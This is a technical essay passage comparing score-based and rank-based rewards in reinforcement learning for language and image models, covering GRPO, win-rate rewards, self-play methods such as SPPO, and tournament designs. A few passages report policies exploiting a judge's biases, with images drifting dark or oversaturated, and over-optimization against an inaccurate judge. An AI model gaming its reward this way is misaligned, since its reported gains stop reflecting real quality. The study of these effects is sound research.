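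Comparisons are most likely to help when a policy's samples differ in substance but would get the same score on a coarse scale. Scores are safer when the task has a definite standard and the samples differ mainly in style. The choice of judge may matter more than the choice of format. On JudgeBench, the 21 models tested by Norman and colleagues ranged from 64.5% to 96.4% accuracy in direct comparisons, a much wider gap than Yu found between comparing and scoring.

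## What is lost when quality gaps become ranks?

A pairwise verdict records which answer is better but not by how much. In self-competitive ranking, a slightly better answer and a much better one each earn a single win. Supporters of ranking consider this a strength because they believe the gaps between a judge's scores are mostly unreliable.

### Why discard the gaps?

Reward models usually learn from choices between two answers. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this makes only the order of their scores trustworthy, and a lead of 0.6 points might reflect a real difference in quality for some answers and mean nothing for others. *GOPO* (2026) replaces each score with its rank in the group before calculating advantages. The resulting policy earned higher rewards than a GRPO policy throughout training. By step 175 it had matched GRPO's final validation reward, and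 it won 52% of comparisons with the final GRPO policy.

Treating scores as pure order goes too far. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the size of a lead determines the chance of winning, so gaps carry information if the model fits the judge's preferences. *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He et al., 2026) gives a reason to doubt the fit. For a labelled pair of answers, the training loss is log(1 + e^(−δ)), where δ is the preferred answer's lead. The loss keeps falling as δ grows, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. The gap grows without limit only if the pair's labels never conflict, as when it has just one label. If 70% of annotators preferred the answer, the loss would be lowest at a lead of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and training would stop widening the gap there.

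Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, measured the noise in a judge's scores while training agents for open-ended tasks such as planning trips. They had the judge repeatedly score each answer in a group of answers to the same query. The scores for a single answer varied about as much between repeats as scores did between answers. They expect the problem to grow during training because, as the policy improves, its answers become more alike and their scores bunch together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1.

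This measurement covers only one query. Averaging repeated scores is also a simpler way to reduce random noise than ranking. For a group of eight answers, scoring each one seven times would take 56 calls, as many as comparing every pair in both orders, and averaging those scores would cut the noise by a factor of about 2.6.

The training results fit the noise explanation but don't prove it. On a travel-planning benchmark, GRPO with pointwise scores left the policy's win rate at 16.4%, the same as after fine-tuning, whereas ranking answers in tournaments raised it to 41.8%. However, the tournament judge also read each agent's reasoning and tool calls, while the pointwise judge read only the final answer.

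### The same scores, turned into win rates

Wang, Li and colleagues ran a more controlled test of *Pref-GRPO*, their 2025 method for training image generators. They trained the model FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, with eight images per prompt. When the reward was a score from the judge UnifiedReward, the scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. When the score came from HPSv2 instead, the colours became severely oversaturated after about 160 steps. Neither problem appeared when a third judge compared the images with each other and each image's reward was its win rate.

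That result could reflect a better judge, so Wang, Li and colleagues also went back to UnifiedReward's scores and used them only to count how many of the other images each image outscored. The two benchmarks in the table test whether an image matches its prompt.

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates calculated from those scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
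| Win rates from direct comparisons | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Turning the same scores into win rates substantially reduced the drift toward dark images, and Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that relative rewards are the main source of stability. Ranking accounts for less of the improvement on benchmarks. On UniGenBench, converting scores into win rates added only 0.70 of the 5.84 points gained, and the other 5.14 came with the new judge.

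Niu and colleagues also found that discarding the gaps between scores helped a little, while changing the judge helped much more. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to write, and converting one reward model's scores into ranks raised its result on a writing benchmark from 72.88 to 73.64. Doing the same with a second reward model's scores raised the result from 73.12 to 74.71. With a judge they had trained to rank several answers together, the result was 81.33.

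### Eight answers, one fixed ladder

If the verdicts are consistent and contain no ties, eight answers always win 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons. The mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 2.29, so the advantages are +1.53, +1.09, +0.65, +0.22, −0.22, −0.65, −1.09 and −1.53. These advantages are the same for eight nearly identical answers as for eight that range from excellent to incoherent. Zhang and colleagues rescale their ranks to run from 0 to 1, but normalisation gives the same eight numbers.

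The ladder can badly misrepresent a group. Suppose seven answers are about equally good and one is terrible:

| Score | Advantage from scores | Advantage from ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 8.7 | +0.50 | +1.53 |
| 8.6 | +0.46 | +1.09 |
| 8.5 | +0.42 | +0.65 |
| 8.4 | +0.38 | +0.22 |
| 8.3 | +0.34 | −0.22 |
| 8.2 | +0.30 | −0.65 |
| 8.1 | +0.25 | −1.09 |
| 1.0 | −2.64 | −1.53 |

With scores, the update mainly makes the terrible answer less likely, while ranks also make it discourage three good answers. Under ranks, the penalty for the answer that scored 8.1 is more than two thirds of the penalty for the one that scored 1.0. Ranks would be safer if the 1.0 were a mistake, since they limit how much one extreme score can affect the update. Whether to discard the gaps therefore depends on whether extreme scores are usually mistaken or accurate.

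This limit may explain why win rates reduced the drift toward dark images. In a group of eight, an image with an unusually high score can get an advantage of up to +2.65 from its score, but only +1.53 from its rank. An image that exploits the judge's preference for dark images would therefore gain less from an extreme score.

Small quality gaps can still have large effects when samples are ranked. With scores, a developer can keep the updates for nearly tied groups small by not dividing by the group's standard deviation. That doesn't help with strict ranks, because the reward itself amplifies small gaps: the win counts have a standard deviation of 2.29 in every group, however close the samples are in quality.

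### What remains of margin awareness

Within a single group, the difference between two answers' win counts is one plus the number of other answers that happen to rank between them, whatever the size of the quality gap. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' claim that win counts reflect the size of quality gaps.

Averaged over many groups, the claim is partly right. If F(q) is the share of the policy's answers that an answer of quality q would beat, its expected number of wins in a group of eight is

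E[wins] = 7 · F(q)

Better answers have higher expected rewards, and nearly identical answers have nearly the same expected reward. But F(q) is a quantile, so it measures how unusual an answer's quality is for the current policy. If quality follows a normal distribution, improving from the average to one standard deviation above it adds 2.4 expected wins, while improving from two standard deviations above to three adds only 0.15. An exceptional answer therefore receives little more reward than a very good one, even if the difference matters a great deal to a reader.

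Uncertain verdicts can also carry information about quality gaps. If a judge tossed a coin for every pair, the win counts would have a standard deviation of about 1.32, compared with 2.29 for a strict ranking. A group of equally good answers would then produce a smaller update, provided that training did not divide by the standard deviation. If each pair received eight such votes, each counted as an eighth of a win, the standard deviation would fall to 0.47.

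Wang and colleagues' best version of self-competitive ranking discards information about margins. A majority vote turns a 5–3 split into a full win, and the step that resolves cyclic preferences always produces a strict order, so every group receives the full range of rank rewards. Yet with the larger judge and a policy that reasons before it answers, this version beat the one-vote version on all five benchmarks. The differences were small, but they suggest that margin awareness doesn't explain why self-competitive ranking works.

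### Winners in bad groups and losers in good ones

Ranks don't show whether a group of answers is good or bad as a whole. In a group of eight, the best answer gets an advantage of +1.53 even if all eight fail, and the worst gets −1.53 even if all eight are excellent.

*RLP* (2025) defends this kind of update with a worked example in which all four samples have negative rewards. A positive advantage then means only that a sample is less harmful than its peers. Moving probability from the worst samples to the less harmful ones still raises the average reward, so the update improves the policy even though it makes some harmful samples more likely.

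Niu and colleagues provide some evidence for this view. On mathematics problems, they replaced the group's mean with a fixed baseline, so that the sign of an answer's advantage no longer depended on the other samples. Both ordinary GRPO and their ranking method performed significantly worse, and accuracy declined late in training. Judging each answer against an absolute standard therefore seems risky, at least with the baselines they tried.

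The harm from a forced winner depends on why the judge chose it. If eight answers are equally good and the judge orders them at random, each has an expected advantage of zero, and the only harm is a noisier update. Wang, Li and colleagues reversed 10% of their image comparisons at random, and the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. A consistent bias doesn't average out, so the answer it favors most gets an advantage of +1.53 every time.

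*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) trains the reward model to spread its scores further apart to prevent arbitrary winners. The added training term has no effect on answers with identical scores, and it would also widen score gaps caused by bias.

Ranking also makes progress harder to see. Comparing every pair in a group of eight samples always produces 28 wins, so the average reward is the same at the end of training as at the beginning. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which also rewards a policy's samples for beating each other, uses the training reward only to check that the calculation is working and measures improvement with separate tests.

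### Ties, partial wins and skipped groups

The simplest fix is to let the judge declare ties, which count as half a win for each answer. In the group with seven good answers and one terrible one, each good answer would then have 4 wins and the terrible one none. The advantages would be +0.38 and −2.65, close to those computed from the scores. If all eight answers tied, each would have 3.5 wins and the update would be zero.

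Ties work badly with the division by the standard deviation, though. Suppose the judge declares a tie for every pair except one. The winner of that comparison has 4 wins, the loser has 3 and the others have 3.5, so the standard deviation is only 0.25. The winner's advantage is +2.00, more than an answer would get for beating all seven others in a strict ranking. Without the division, the winner's advantage would be 0.5, and the answer that beat all seven others would get 3.5. Allowing ties also helps only if judges declare them, and the judges in Tripathi and colleagues' formatting test rarely did.

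Partial wins keep more detail than a majority vote. An answer that gets five of eight votes can earn 0.625 of a win instead of a full one. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) uses a related method for combinatorial optimisation, giving comparisons more weight when the difference in reward is larger, so that near-ties stay only weakly separated. This works well when a program can calculate the rewards exactly. For stories or conversations, the judge would have to estimate the size of the gap, and ranking was meant to avoid relying on those estimates.

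A developer could also skip uninformative groups. With right-or-wrong rewards, these are easy to spot because all the rewards are equal. Strict ranks are never equal, but a developer can detect guessing by counting cycles in the judge's raw verdicts, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Random verdicts on eight answers produce an average of 14 cycles among the 56 possible trios, while a consistent ranking produces none. Skipping groups with many cycles would remove some of the noise, as long as the cycles were counted before any were repaired, but it would not catch a judge that consistently prefers the wrong thing.

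### Adding ranks to verified answers

Where a program can check the final answer, ranks can supplement the check instead of replacing it. Niu and colleagues propose two reward schemes, both of which use an answer's rank r in its group, with 1 for the best and r_max for the worst. The hybrid scheme adds a small bonus to the verified reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

reward = correctness + τ · tanh(r_max/r − 1)

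With τ = 0.1, the bonus is always below 0.1, so the best wrong answer still earns far less than the worst correct one. The pure scheme, designed for tasks without a verifier, uses only the rank:

reward = (r_max − r) / (r_max − 1)

This is the fixed ladder again, from 1 down to 0. On mathematics problems, both schemes first re-sort the judge's ranking to put correct answers above wrong ones, and shorter correct answers above much longer ones. The judge's preference decides the order only where these rules don't.

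The small bonus becomes large when every answer is correct, because the correctness rewards cancel and GRPO usually divides what remains by the group's standard deviation. Eight correct answers then get advantages of +1.12, +1.10, +0.93, +0.47, −0.13, −0.71, −1.20 and −1.58, so half of them would become less likely. To prevent this, Niu and colleagues clip the advantages so that a correct answer never gets less than −0.001 and a wrong one never gets more than +0.001. The clipping restores the absolute information that ranking had removed, since a group of correct answers now produces almost no negative advantage and a group of wrong answers almost no positive advantage.

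They trained two models, with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, and averaged the results over eight mathematics benchmarks and two kinds of logic puzzle:

| Method | Mathematics, 1.5B | Logic, 1.5B | Mathematics, 8B | Logic, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 53.4 | 12.5 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| Hybrid ranks | 55.4 | 24.8 | 65.9 | 64.8 |
| Pure ranks | 55.5 | 18.8 | 64.1 | 61.9 |

Much of the gain from ranking seems to come from groups that GRPO cannot use because the answers are all right or all wrong. On a medium-difficulty dataset, the share of prompts with both right and wrong answers fell from about 60% to 40% during GRPO training. Larger groups are less often all right or all wrong, and ranking lost its advantage as group size increased. With 8 samples per prompt, the ranking method scored 55.3 and GRPO scored 54.3, but with 16 both scored 55.4.

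Ranking answers with a trained judge scored only slightly higher than ranking them mostly at random. Niu and colleagues tested a version that put correct answers above wrong ones but otherwise ordered them at random. On four mathematics benchmarks, GRPO averaged 36.3, random order 37.5 and the trained judge 38.0. They attribute the random version's gain over GRPO to putting correct answers first, but GRPO already rewards correct answers over wrong ones. The clipping is a more likely cause, if the random version used it. When all eight answers in a group were correct, training would then reinforce a few of them at random and penalize none, whereas GRPO would get no training signal from the group. Variation between runs could also account for some of the difference.

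### Ranking only when the verified rewards are equal

*Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the verified rewards whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers. It uses a judge only when all the rewards are equal, which happened in 43% to 45% of groups. The judge compares the reasoning behind the answers. Among correct solutions, it tends to mark down those with logical gaps. Among wrong ones, it ranks a structured attempt, such as looking for a pattern in small cases, above an unsupported guess.

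In the full tournament, the judge compares every pair in random order, and each solution's reward is its win rate, with half a win for a tie. In a shorter version, the judge compares each new solution with up to three earlier ones: the current best, median and worst. Raw win rates would then be unfair because the solutions face different opponents, so Zhou and colleagues instead fit a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each solution's strength from its results and the strength of its opponents. A penalty on large strengths prevents extreme estimates for solutions that have won all of their few comparisons. The last step rescales the strengths so that the weakest solution gets 0 and the strongest gets 1.

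The policy was an 8-billion-parameter model from Mistral, and the judge was the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath-V2. Scores are averages over six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming.

| Reward | Groups judged | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Verified rewards only | None | 46.3 |
| Pointwise scores | All | 47.3 |
| Full tournament | All | 51.6 |
| Verified rewards and pointwise scores | Uniform only | 51.3 |
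| Verified rewards and full tournament | Uniform only | 53.5 |
| Verified rewards and short tournament | Uniform only | 53.9 |

Using the judge's pointwise scores in uniform groups raised the average by 5.0 points, and replacing those scores with a full tournament added another 2.2. Having any reward in these groups therefore mattered more than whether the judge compared samples or scored them individually. Ranking every group was worse than ranking only the uniform ones, which makes sense if a program that checks answers is more reliable than a judge.

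Training was also faster with the tournaments. The run with verified rewards alone discarded uniform groups and kept sampling until its batch was full, which took an average of 908 solutions per step. The tournament runs needed about half as many. Each step took 41% less time with the full tournament and 27% less with the short one, whose solutions were longer. These figures are for elapsed time and don't count the compute used by the judge, which was more than 80 times the size of the policy.

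Zhou and colleagues' method still produces a winner in almost every uniform group. Rescaling the strengths to run from 0 to 1 hides whether the solutions were nearly equal, and a group gives no update only if the judge finds no difference between them. Unlike Niu and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues do not clip the advantages, so the best wrong solution becomes more likely and the worst correct one less likely. Their results suggest that this can be worthwhile when a strong judge can find real differences in the reasoning, but they did not test a version with clipping.

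## Can a policy improve against an opponent that is itself?

When a policy's answers compete with each other, the opponents improve along with the policy. Wang and colleagues regard this as a defect. They argue for fixed anchors because they expect a moving target to make updates noisier and training less stable, and this argument applies equally to self-competitive ranking. They did not test it by training against anchors from the current policy, and they report no measure of instability.

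Self-play researchers, whose methods produced the strongest programs for Go and chess, hold the opposite view. An opponent that is too weak always loses and one that is too strong always wins, so neither shows the learner how to improve, whereas a copy of the learner is always a fair match. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) gave this view a mathematical basis in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their method rewards each sample with its win rate against other samples from the same policy, which is self-competitive ranking without repairing cycles.

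### Earlier forms of the idea

Self-critical sequence training, from 2016, used the policy's own most likely output as the baseline. A sampled output became more likely only if it scored higher than this baseline. The verdict-probability method that Wang and colleagues compare with ranking similarly uses the current policy's most likely answer as its reference. Both this method and self-competitive ranking therefore have moving opponents, so the gap between their results can't show whether moving opponents do harm.

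*Ranked Reward* (2018), by Laterre, Cohen and colleagues, applied self-play to packing items into the smallest possible box, a problem with no opponent. The program kept its last 250 scores and set a threshold at a chosen percentile of them. A new solution earned +1 if it beat the threshold and −1 if it fell short, with ties broken at random, so the program had to keep beating its own recent scores. With the threshold at the 50th percentile, it had a roughly even chance of earning +1 however good it became.

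On problems with 10 items, every threshold tested led to faster learning than the raw score did. One likely reason is that the best possible packing scored 1.0 and the next best 0.96, a difference too small to learn from easily. The 75th percentile worked best in training, but the 50th gave the best final results on problems with 20 to 50 items. With this method, a solution can lose merely because its problem was harder than the recent ones. Ranking within a group avoids this because it compares answers to the same prompt.

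### A policy always wins half its games against itself

Let P(y ≻ y′) be the probability that the judge prefers answer y to answer y′, with the order of presentation randomised. One of the two must win, so P(y ≻ y′) + P(y′ ≻ y) = 1. The win rate of a policy π against a policy ρ is

W(π, ρ) = Σ π(y) ρ(y′) P(y ≻ y′)

with the sum running over all pairs of answers. If both answers come from π, swapping their names changes nothing, so W(π, π) must equal 1 − W(π, π). Therefore

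W(π, π) = ½

for every policy, good or bad.

This identity settles part of the dispute. Wang and colleagues split the gradient of the average reward into two terms, one for the improving answers and one, the baseline drift, for the improving opponents. When the opponents come from the current policy, the average reward is constant, so its gradient is zero and the two terms cancel. A training method that followed both terms would therefore never change the policy.

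GRPO doesn't differentiate the rewards, so it follows the gradient of W(π, ρ) with ρ held fixed at the current policy. Each update is therefore an ordinary step toward beating a frozen copy of the policy, and the program makes a new copy before the next step.

The rewards still fall as the opponents improve, but that need not matter. Suppose a policy writes only two kinds of answer, A and B. A always beats B, and two answers of the same kind are equally likely to win.

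| Share of A in the policy | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The reward for A drops from 0.95 to 0.55 as the policy learns to write it, and the reward for B drops by the same amount. Subtracting the group's mean removes this shared decline.

With more kinds of answer, the gaps can change, but the answers stay in the same order if the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, because an answer with a higher score has a higher expected win rate against any set of opponents. The best answer then stays best throughout training, and a moving opponent has a practical advantage. Raising an answer's score by one point raises its chance of winning from 50% to 73% against an opponent of equal strength, but only from 95% to 98% against one already three points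 behind. Dividing by the standard deviation can enlarge the smaller difference, but it also enlarges the noise in the verdicts.

### Why the reward curve shows nothing

The identity also explains why the average reward in self-competitive ranking stays flat throughout training. A policy that has degenerated into gibberish earns as much as an excellent one. (The identity does not cover self-critical training, because a policy's most likely answer may be better or worse than its typical sample.)

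Developers therefore need an outside test. Wang and colleagues chose among checkpoints by comparing each one's answers to 500 validation prompts with GPT-4o's. Their self-competitive runs used this fixed opponent only to select a checkpoint.

Checking that each new version of a policy beats the last is not enough to show that the policy is improving. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the policy can move from C to B to A and back to C, beating its predecessor at each step but ending where it began.

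### What a cycle does to fixed and moving opponents

Cycles are the case in which fixed and moving opponents lead to different places. Suppose a policy's answers to a prompt are 50% A, 30% B and 20% C, and the three kinds form the cycle just described. If the anchors are a large sample from this starting policy, the win rates against them are

- A: 0.30 + 0.50/2 = 0.55
- B: 0.20 + 0.30/2 = 0.35
- C: 0.50 + 0.20/2 = 0.60

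C wins most often, and its reward never changes, so training pushes the policy toward writing C every time. A policy that always writes C beats the anchors 60% of the time but loses every comparison with B. C had the highest win rate only because the starting policy wrote a lot of A. With a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the policy would still move toward C but would stop before it wrote only C.

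In self-play, the reward for C falls as C becomes common, and the reward for B rises. The standard rule in the theory of such games updates the policy by

new π(y) ∝ π(y) · exp(η · W(y, π))

where W(y, π) is the win rate of answer y against the current policy, η is the step size, and the sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to one. With η = 2, the shares develop as follows. The last two columns give the kind of answer that does best against each policy and how often it wins.

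| Policy | A | B | C | Best reply | Its win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 20% | C | 60% |
| After 5 updates | 18% | 16% | 66% | B | 74% |
| After 10 updates | 10% | 80% | 9% | A | 86% |
| After 14 updates | 79% | 19% | 2% | C | 80% |
| Average of all 15 policies | 32% | 39% | 29% | A | 55% |
| Trained on fixed anchors | 0% | 0% | 100% | B | 100% |

The policy swings from A to C to B and back to A. Every later policy in the table is easier to beat than the starting one, but their average is close to an even mixture, which no reply can beat more than half the time. Taking more, smaller steps brings the average even closer to that mixture.

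The even mixture is the minimax winner here, the policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Swamy and colleagues borrow the concept from voting theory. It has an intuitive appeal if the cycle comes from three groups of readers with different tastes, because always writing C leaves the same readers dissatisfied every time, while a mixture leaves different readers dissatisfied at different times. The appeal is weaker if the cycle is only noise in the judge's verdicts. A minimax winner always exists, and if one answer beats all the others, it is the policy that always writes that answer. This is probably the usual case, since judges' verdicts form cycles in only a small share of trios.

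### Why one player is enough

The classical way to find a minimax winner is to train two policies against each other, which is often unstable and requires keeping both in memory. Swamy and colleagues prove that the second policy is unnecessary. One player's win is the other's loss, so the game is the same from either side. If both players start with the same policy, they get the same rewards, make the same update, and remain identical in every later round. A single policy playing itself therefore produces the same sequence of policies as the pair.

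Their main theorem says where that sequence leads. It requires a no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average result over many rounds is almost as good as that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Let R(T) be the total shortfall after T rounds, measured in wins. The one-half identity gives a short version of the proof. The policy's win rate in each round is exactly ½, so no fixed policy ρ could have averaged more than ½ + R(T)/T against the sequence π₁, …, π_T. Facing the whole sequence in turn is the same, on average, as facing the mixture π̄ that picks one member at random for each answer. Hence

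W(ρ, π̄) ≤ ½ + R(T)/T for every policy ρ

For common algorithms, R(T) grows in proportion to the square root of T, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the remaining error. When one policy clearly beats all the others, Swamy and colleagues prove that the error shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to 1/T.

Training on a reward model can fail to find the minimax winner. Suppose *a* beats *b* 70% of the time, *b* always beats *c*, and *c* always beats *a*. The minimax winner outputs *a* and *b* with probability 5/12 each and *c* with probability 2/12. A Bradley-Terry reward model gives its highest score to *b*, even though *b* loses to *a* 70% of the time.

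Repairing cycles, as Wang and colleagues do, doesn't reliably stop the policy from circling, because the repair works within one group at a time. Suppose it discards C's win over A whenever a group contains all three kinds of answer. If B has fallen to 5% of the policy's output, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no B. Those groups have no cycle to repair, so C still beats A and becomes more common.

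### Tests on simple choices and simulated robots

Swamy and colleagues tested the theory without language models. The first task had three options, with cyclic preferences built from three groups of voters whose sizes varied between runs. After 50 million steps of PPO, the average choices matched the minimax winner almost exactly. The policy trained with a reward model typically settled on a single option. This was a risk because its reward model changed only once every 16 policy updates. In theory, updating the reward model more often might have led the policy to the mixture, but it made training unstable.

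The second task used a simulated four-legged robot on a flat surface. A run lost to any run that finished up to 45 degrees ahead of it around the centre, and the preference rule also favoured runs that finished further out, up to a radius of 10. During training, the robot's finishing points traced full circles at about that radius, and this happened with all ten random seeds.

Other tests compared self-play with a reward model on standard control tasks, where a true reward determined which run was better. Self-play learned at least as quickly, even though those conditions suit a reward model, and it used about 1 million calls to the judge instead of 2.5 million. When the researchers reversed some verdicts at random, self-play matched the reward model on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages over many noisy verdicts as it learns, while self-play trains the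 policy directly on each one.

The reward model in these tests kept learning from the policy's latest behaviour, so its rewards also changed during training. Freezing it partway through consistently made the policy worse. The tests froze the reward model rather than an opponent, but they show that keeping the reward fixed can do more harm than letting it change.

These experiments had no prompts, so the program could compare each new run with a queue of 10 to 1,000 earlier ones. Answers to different prompts can't be compared this way, so a language model must write several answers to each prompt.

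### The guarantee covers the average, but developers keep the last policy

The theorem applies to the average of the policies in the sequence, not to each individual policy. In the example with three kinds of answer, each update makes the policy more lopsided unless the three shares are already equal. The three win rates always add up to 1.5, so the exponential factors multiply the product of the shares by exp(1.5η). Rescaling then divides the product by more than that, so it shrinks. The product is largest for an even mixture, so the policy moves away from the even mixture while its average approaches it. The robot's circles show the same difference between individual policies and the sequence. They mark where successive versions of the policy finished, so it is the whole sequence that covers the space evenly.

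To use the policy that the theorem covers, a developer would have to store every version and pick one at random for each prompt. Averaging the versions' parameters would take fewer resources, but it produces a different policy without that guarantee. In practice, storing every version is unnecessary if the judge has a clear favourite, because the last policy also approaches that favourite. Swamy and colleagues' practical algorithm returns the single version that does best on validation data.

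Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, brought the approach to language models with a method called SPPO. In each round, the current policy writes five answers to each prompt, and a judge estimates every answer's win rate against the group. Training then minimises

[ log(π(y)/πₜ(y)) − η(W(y, πₜ) − ½) ]²

where πₜ is the policy at the start of the round. An answer that wins 70% of its comparisons should become exp(0.2η) times as likely, and one that wins half should stay as it is. Wu and colleagues justify the ½ by assuming that each verdict is as likely to go one way as the other. The one-half identity gives a more general reason, at least when η is small: the exact value depends mainly on the policy's average win rate against itself, which is ½ under any judge.

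SPPO is also a compromise between the two sides of the dispute, because the opponent changes only between rounds. Over three rounds with about 20,000 prompts each, the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 17.1% to 28.5% for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, and from 22.9% to 38.8% for a Llama model with 8 billion. The judge had only 0.4 billion parameters. In the same setup, the Mistral model was also trained with repeated rounds of direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of winning and losing answers without a separate reward model. Its score reached 24.2% in the second round and fell to 22.3% in the third.

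These results show that a policy can improve for a few rounds against recent copies of itself. They provide little evidence about the theorem, because it covers a mixture of all the policies over many rounds and each score measures only the latest policy.

### Pulling the policy back toward a reference

Nash learning from human feedback, from 2023, changes the game so that the last policy converges as well. Each player pays a penalty for moving away from a reference policy μ. In the general form given by Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, the first player maximises and the second minimises

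W(π, π′) − τ · D(π, μ) + τ · D(π′, μ)

where D measures the distance between two policies and τ sets the size of the penalty. As Tang and colleagues describe the 2023 method, its opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference, with probabilities proportional to π^(1−ητ) · μ^(ητ), so part of the opponent moves and part stays fixed.

When preferences form a cycle, the penalty counteracts the outward drift, so the policy can converge, but it converges to the solution of the penalised game. If the reference strongly prefers A, the final policy will also lean toward A, and another policy may beat it more than half the time. A larger τ makes the policy more stable but keeps it closer to the reference.

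Tang and colleagues keep the ordinary self-play opponent and add the penalty to SPPO's training objective, which lets them use several measures of distance. They prove that the last policy converges if the updates are exact and the distance measure meets certain conditions. They also continued unpenalised SPPO for nine rounds with the Mistral model, and its score peaked at 29.2% in the third. With two penalties combined, the score after three rounds was 35.4%. The gain was 4.9 points for the Llama model but only 1.3 for a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters.

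The proof doesn't fully account for the best result. One of the two penalties lowered the raw win rate when used alone, and Tang and colleagues suspect it violates a condition of their theorem. They included it because it shortened the answers, with the stated aim of raising the length-corrected score they report. The policy reached 34.2% with only the other penalty, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on including this one.

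These experiments also do not show that the policy had been circling. Tang and colleagues attribute the decline in later rounds to over-optimization against an inaccurate judge, and a fixed opponent would not make that judge more accurate. The penalty may have helped simply by keeping the policy near the kinds of answer the judge could assess.

### Overconfident verdicts on similar answers

In *S-SPPO*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also trace the problem to the judge. They found that SPPO's judge often gives a decisive win rate to one of two answers with almost the same meaning. SPPO uses that win rate as an exact target, so the policy learns to distinguish between answers that hardly differ.

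The decline that Chen and colleagues want to explain is small and appears on only some benchmarks. Over three rounds, the Llama model trained with SPPO kept improving on AlpacaEval 2 but fell from 31.0 to 29.8 on Arena-Hard and from 8.01 to 7.93 on MT-Bench. They call the Arena-Hard result a severe collapse, which is hard to justify for a drop of 1.2 points. The Mistral model improved on Arena-Hard in every round, from 18.7 to 23.3.

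Their main remedy shrinks the win rate toward ½ when the answers are similar:

corrected win rate = ½ + (1 − S) · (win rate − ½)

S is the similarity in meaning between the two answers, measured from 0 to 1 by a separate model. At S = 0.9, the correction reduces a win rate of 0.95 to 0.545. S is the same whichever answer comes first, so the two players' corrected chances of winning still add to one and the theory of self-play still applies. A second term in the training objective keeps the policy's internal representations of the winning and losing answers apart.

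With both changes, the Llama model rose from 30.0 to 31.5 on Arena-Hard over the three rounds, and its final length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score was 41.0%, against 38.8% for SPPO. In a test with a different AI judge, correcting the win rates alone raised the final score from 44.8% to 46.2%, and adding the second term raised it to 47.5%. The correction could do harm where small differences matter, as in mathematics, where two solutions can be nearly identical in meaning except for one wrong digit.

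## How many comparisons does a useful ranking need?

Measuring each answer's win rate against all the others in its group takes many comparisons. A group of m answers contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs, which is 28 for eight answers, 120 for sixteen and 2,016 for the 64 answers per question in the original GRPO experiment. Judging each pair in both orders doubles these numbers.

If a judge's verdicts were always consistent, most of those calls would be unnecessary. Once A had beaten B and B had beaten C, a program could infer that A beats C. An ordinary sorting algorithm could then order eight answers with at most 17 comparisons, and sixteen with at most 49. But real judges make mistakes, and when a program infers verdicts, one mistake can misplace several answers. Comparing all pairs is safer because each of eight answers meets seven opponents, so a wrong verdict changes its total by only one win.

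### Five ways to run a tournament

Zhang and colleagues looked for a middle course in ArenaRL, their method for training agents on open-ended tasks. Each match takes two calls to the judge. The judge reads both agents' reasoning, tool calls and final answers, gives each agent a score, and then does the same with the order reversed. The higher total wins. They tested five designs, with these costs for eight answers:

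- Round robin compares every pair and ranks answers by win rate. It takes 28 matches.
- Anchor ranking has the policy write one answer by always choosing the most likely token, then compares the seven random samples with it. It takes 7 matches, but never compares two samples directly.
- Seeded single elimination uses anchor ranking to draw up a knockout bracket, for 14 matches in total.
- Double elimination starts from a random draw and removes an answer after its second defeat. It takes about 14 matches.
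- The Swiss system plays three rounds of four matches, pairing answers with the same record. It breaks ties by adding up the wins of each answer's opponents.

Unlike Wang and colleagues' anchors, the anchor here is new at every step and belongs to the group. It receives an advantage like the other answers. This slightly biases the update because the policy-gradient formula assumes that every answer is a random sample.

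Other schedules fall between these extremes. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), on software agents, runs five Swiss-style rounds among eight attempts, or 20 comparisons, and fits a Bradley-Terry model to the results. With six attempts, this schedule saves no comparisons, because five rounds of three matches cover every pair. Zhou and colleagues' short tournament compares each new solution with up to three opponents, so a group of eight needs at most 18 comparisons.

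### Eight answers in a seeded bracket

Suppose anchor ranking puts eight answers in the order A to H. The bracket pairs the strongest with the weakest, the second strongest with the second weakest, and so on. In this example, E and C each beat a higher seed:

| Round | Matches | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| First round | A–H, C–F, D–E, B–G | A, C, E, B |
| Semifinals | A–C, E–B | C, B |
| Final | C–B | B |

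B comes first and C second. The losing semifinalists, A and E, take third and fourth place, in the order of the scores they have accumulated. The four first-round losers fill the last four places by the same rule. With places numbered from 0, the reward is

r = 1 − place / (m − 1)

so B gets 1, C gets 0.86 and the last answer gets 0. Normalisation turns these rewards into the same fixed ladder as any strict ranking of eight, from +1.53 to −1.53.

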